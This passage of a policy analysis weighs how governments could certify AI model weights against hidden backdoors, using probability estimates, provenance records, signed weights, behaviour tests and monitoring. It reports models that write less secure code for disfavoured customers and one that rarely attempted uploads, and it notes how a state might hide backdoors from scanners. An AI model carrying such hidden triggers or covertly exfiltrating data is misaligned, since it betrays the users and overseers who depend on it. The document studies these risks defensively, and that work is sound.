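| 1% | 0.7% | 0.05% |
| 5% | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| 30% | 23% | 2.1% |

The starting estimates imply very different beliefs about China. For a planted backdoor to exist, the state must want one in a public model, it must get the developer to cooperate, and the developer must succeed without anyone exposing it. If each step is equally likely given the steps before it, an estimate of 30% implies that each is about 67% likely. An estimate of 5% implies about 37%, and an estimate of 1% implies about 22%.

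American agencies accused six Chinese developers of distillation. If the main model of each developer has a 30% chance of containing a backdoor, nearly two of the six should be expected to contain one. Nobody has publicly shown that any of them does, which is weak evidence against the 30% estimate. An official who chooses 1% has to explain why a state that spies on foreign governments would hardly ever use this method. One possible reason is that discovery of a backdoor would ruin the foreign market for Chinese models.

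The product in the earlier example costs $1 million to replace and could do $50 million of damage, so the agency should replace it if the chance of a backdoor is above about 2%. After a clean result on the 30% test, the official who starts at 1% keeps the product and the other two replace it, as they all would have done without testing. That result changes the decision only for someone who starts between about 2% and 2.8%. A clean result on the 95% test changes it for anyone who starts between about 2% and 29%.

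The detection rate, *d*, is partly an assumption too. Microsoft's scanner found 88% of the backdoors that researchers had planted in fairly small models, but a state that had studied the scanner might hide a backdoor better. An official who thinks China is likely to plant backdoors will probably also think it is good at hiding them, so the same suspicion raises the official's estimate of *p* and lowers their estimate of *d*.

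Repeating a weak test does not help much if it misses the same backdoor every time. Running five different tests would be better. If each had a 30% chance of finding a backdoor and their failures were independent, the chance that at least one would find it is about 83% (1 − 0.7^5). But tests that all depend on guessing the trigger would tend to fail together.

Officials can also read too much into an alarm. Suppose the 95% test wrongly flags 5% of clean models. If an official initially puts the chance of a backdoor at 1%, an alarm raises it to only about 16%, so the alarm is probably false. That justifies examining the model more closely, but not announcing that the rival has planted a backdoor.

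### What a certificate could rest on

A certificate can give officials better evidence about whether a model is faulty, or it can require measures that limit the damage if it is. Those limits are especially useful when officials disagree about a rival's intentions.

**Records of origin** list a product's base model, the sources of its training data, whether the developer used distillation, and who changed the weights afterwards. If a Texan company had built its product on a Chinese model, the records would show this, provided the company told the truth. Repeating the training to check the records is expensive and may not produce identical weights. In 2023, Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a cheaper check. The developer saves copies of the weights during training, and the inspector repeats selected stretches to see whether training on the stated data leads from one copy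 to the next. The inspector needs access to the training data, which the leading Chinese and American developers keep private.

**Signed weights** let users detect changes made after release. The developer runs the weights file through a hash function, which produces a short string of characters that changes if even one weight does. The developer signs this string with a secret key, and users check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature can show that a copy from a repository is the file Z.ai released, but it doesn't help if Z.ai signed a model that already had a backdoor.

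Behaviour tests should be the same for every country's models. CAISI compared Chinese models that had only trained refusals with American models that also had filters. A certifier should compare bare weights with bare weights, and finished services with finished services. It should also vary the stated customer while keeping the coding task the same, to check whether the code becomes less secure, as CrowdStrike reported for DeepSeek. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27% in vulnerable programs, it would need about 410 programs for each customer description, compared with the 250 that CrowdStrike used. It would need more if it compared many descriptions.

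Isolation and limited permissions reduce the possible loss. A hijacked agent that can read one folder and cannot delete files will do less harm than one with an administrator's password. If such limits cut the possible damage from $50 million to $5 million, the threshold for replacing the product rises from 2% to 20%. The officials who start at 1% and 5% can then both accept the model without testing it or settling their disagreement about China. The official who starts at 30% would still need a good test.

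Monitoring can catch faults that are too rare for testing to find. Cohere said Qwen3.8-Flash-Next attempted an upload in fewer than one in 100,000 calls. At close to that rate, a service handling 80,000 similar calls a day would have an upload attempt on most days. Someone has to record the model's commands and read the alerts. Monitoring works best when the software also blocks dangerous commands before they run.

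A certificate also needs a **set term**, because attackers learn new ways to exploit a model even if the downloaded copy does not change. The NCSC wanted HCSEC to examine every relevant Huawei product at least once every two years. For an AI model, a one-year term would be a reasonable starting point, with earlier retesting if someone discovers a serious new attack. The certificate should cover one set of weights rather than a family of models, since new versions can arrive quickly. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2.

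### What existing schemes cover

The main existing schemes examine cloud services, ordinary products or developers' procedures. None certifies that a model's weights are free of hidden behaviour.

| Scheme | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP, the US programme for approving cloud services | Access controls, encryption, logging and response to incidents | Whether a model on the service behaves safely. It does not cover a copy on an agency's own server. |
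| Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products | Whether a product meets a written set of security claims. At higher levels, evaluators examine source code. | What the weights will do. China and Russia are outside the agreement under which member countries recognise each other's certificates. |
| ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023 | How an organisation manages AI, including its responsibilities and risk assessments | Whether a particular model is safe |
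| ETSI TS 104 223, a European technical specification from 2025 | Basic security for AI systems throughout their life, including records and protection of data and models | Whether a dishonest developer has hidden something |
| EU AI Act duties for general-purpose models, in effect since August 2025 | Documentation and, for the most powerful models, evaluation and reduction of severe risks | Independent proof. Developers do much of the testing themselves. |

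The AI Act applies to Chinese and American developers alike when they put their models on the EU market, so it is closer to a common standard than to a ban on suppliers from one country. However, it doesn't certify that a model is safe for a ministry to use. Russia's certification laboratories, which search for undocumented functions, face the same difficulty with model weights.

Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, reports that NIST was speeding up work on a standard test of model integrity. He suggests that NIST could also certify model weights, much as Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing company, certifies electrical goods. The comparison works for known faults, such as malicious files, but less well for backdoors, because a model with a backdoor can behave well in testing and badly when a particular input triggers it, which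 ordinary electrical goods do not do. Fedasiuk acknowledges that no certificate can guarantee the absence of a backdoor.

### Checking the assumptions

Intelligence analysts have developed methods for exposing the assumptions behind a judgement. In one, the key assumptions check, they write down a conclusion and list everything that must be true for it to hold. They then ask what supports each assumption and what would show it was wrong.

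Suppose a transport ministry wants to run GLM-5.2 on an isolated server to write software for its own use. Its draft conclusion is that this is safe. That conclusion depends on three assumptions the ministry can check: the server has no route to the internet, the file is the one Z.ai released, and programmers will test the code before installing it. It also depends on the model writing equally secure code for every customer, which the ministry can test, and on nobody having planted a backdoor, which the ministry cannot confirm.

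The ministry should do the same for the opposite conclusion, that it must reject GLM-5.2. That conclusion depends on the assumption that an affordable alternative is safer. If programmers would trust an American model's code without testing it, switching to that model could make the software less secure.

Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* describes a method called analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts start with several explanations rather than one conclusion. They list the evidence and compare each item with every explanation. They look for evidence against each explanation, because much of the evidence for it may fit the others equally well. They then check how much the result depends on a few items of evidence, and name future events that would change their minds.

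The table applies the method to the ministry's case. The last two rows show invented results for GLM-5.2, based on what researchers found in other Chinese models. "Altered copy" means that someone other than Z.ai changed the file after its release.

| Evidence | Ordinary faults only | Side effect of political training | Backdoor planted by the developer | Altered copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary prompts produce no bad answer | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
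| Chinese law requires companies to support intelligence work | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Z.ai did not publish certain safety results | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The file has Z.ai's valid signature | Fits | Fits | Fits | Counts against |
| Code is less secure for customers Beijing dislikes | Counts against | Fits | Fits | Weakly against |
| The gap disappears after retraining removes the political slant | Counts against | Fits | Weakly against | Weakly against |

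The first three rows do not help the ministry choose between the explanations, although officials often cite such facts. Chinese law is a reason to start with a higher estimate of the chance that Z.ai planted a backdoor, but the law would be the same either way. Most of the useful evidence is in the last two rows, which favour a side effect of political training. The ministry could leave its name and purpose out of prompts and test the code for flaws. It should reconsider if the gap persisted after retraining, or if someone found a planted backdoor in another Z.ai model.

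A model could have both a political side effect and a separate backdoor that has never been active. Such a backdoor leaves no evidence to put in the table, so the ministry still has to state its starting estimate openly. It can check that estimate for bias by filling in the same table for OpenAI's gpt-oss. If the evidence is the same but the conclusion differs, the ministry has to justify the difference with evidence about the two states.

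A 2019 study by the psychologists Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel also gives reason for caution about the method. Fifty intelligence analysts worked on a case, some using the method and some not. The researchers found mixed evidence that it reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Its most dependable benefit may be that other people can see which row, or which starting estimate, led to the decision.

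### Common standards or exclusion by country

Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser on China, argues for common standards because he thinks a general ban on Chinese models would fail. Dozens of websites carry copies of the models, and a ban broad enough to work could cover thousands of derivatives whose makers have no connection to the Chinese state. He proposes that repositories keep records of origin and scan files for known signs of poisoning, and that AI services disclose where they send users' data. He would still bar federal contractors from using models that process data on servers in or accessible to countries that the US government has designated as adversaries. This rule depends on where the data go, so an offline copy could comply.

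His proposed safety threshold is more questionable. It would allow American cloud companies to offer only models that pass standard tests, such as CAISI's jailbreak tests, "implicitly excluding many insecure, Chinese-origin AI models". A standard is unfair if officials set the pass mark to exclude a particular country's models. To avoid this, officials could choose the tests and pass mark before seeing the results and apply them to American open-weight models as well. They would also have to accept any Chinese model that passed.

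Even a fair jailbreak test would be a poor guide for a ministry that uses a model offline to write software, because the test does not measure the security of the code the model writes.

The case for excluding models by country starts from the limits of testing. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that the Chinese Communist Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector". If that is right, a company's good record offers little protection, because the state could order it to alter its next model. A country rule is also cheaper to run than an inspection centre for every developer, and it prevents a government from banning DeepSeek but not Alibaba, which is subject to the same laws.

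These are good arguments for excluding foreign models where a hidden fault would be disastrous and no available test is likely to find it. They are weaker for a model that summarises public documents on an isolated computer. Excluding models by country also gives developers less reason to improve, since better engineering cannot end the exclusion. And it won't exclude a model derived from a banned one unless the seller discloses where the model came from.

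In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that includes a power to designate countries as cyber security risks. Suppliers tied to a designated country could then lose access to essential infrastructure. At the World Trade Organization in June, China called the "non-technical risks" behind the proposal unreasonable and arbitrary, according to *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

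By the end of November, EU governments had reportedly dropped the plan to designate countries. *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (Kitson, 2026) says they feared economic retaliation from Beijing. Regulators will assess individual companies instead, though Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) notes that Huawei and other Chinese equipment makers would still face restrictions. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, objected that failing to name high-risk adversaries could weaken the EU's influence. Since the reported reason for the change was fear of retaliation, it is not evidence that Chinese suppliers have become safer.

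Britain's rules of January 2020 combined the two approaches by excluding high-risk suppliers from some functions and limiting them in others. A government could similarly keep AI models from high-risk developers, foreign or domestic, out of power station controls, but allow them to handle public documents after ordinary tests. An agency could also adapt the 35% cap by limiting its reliance on any one developer. It would then be better prepared both for a hidden fault in a Chinese model and for an American order like the one that cut off Fable 5 in June 2026.
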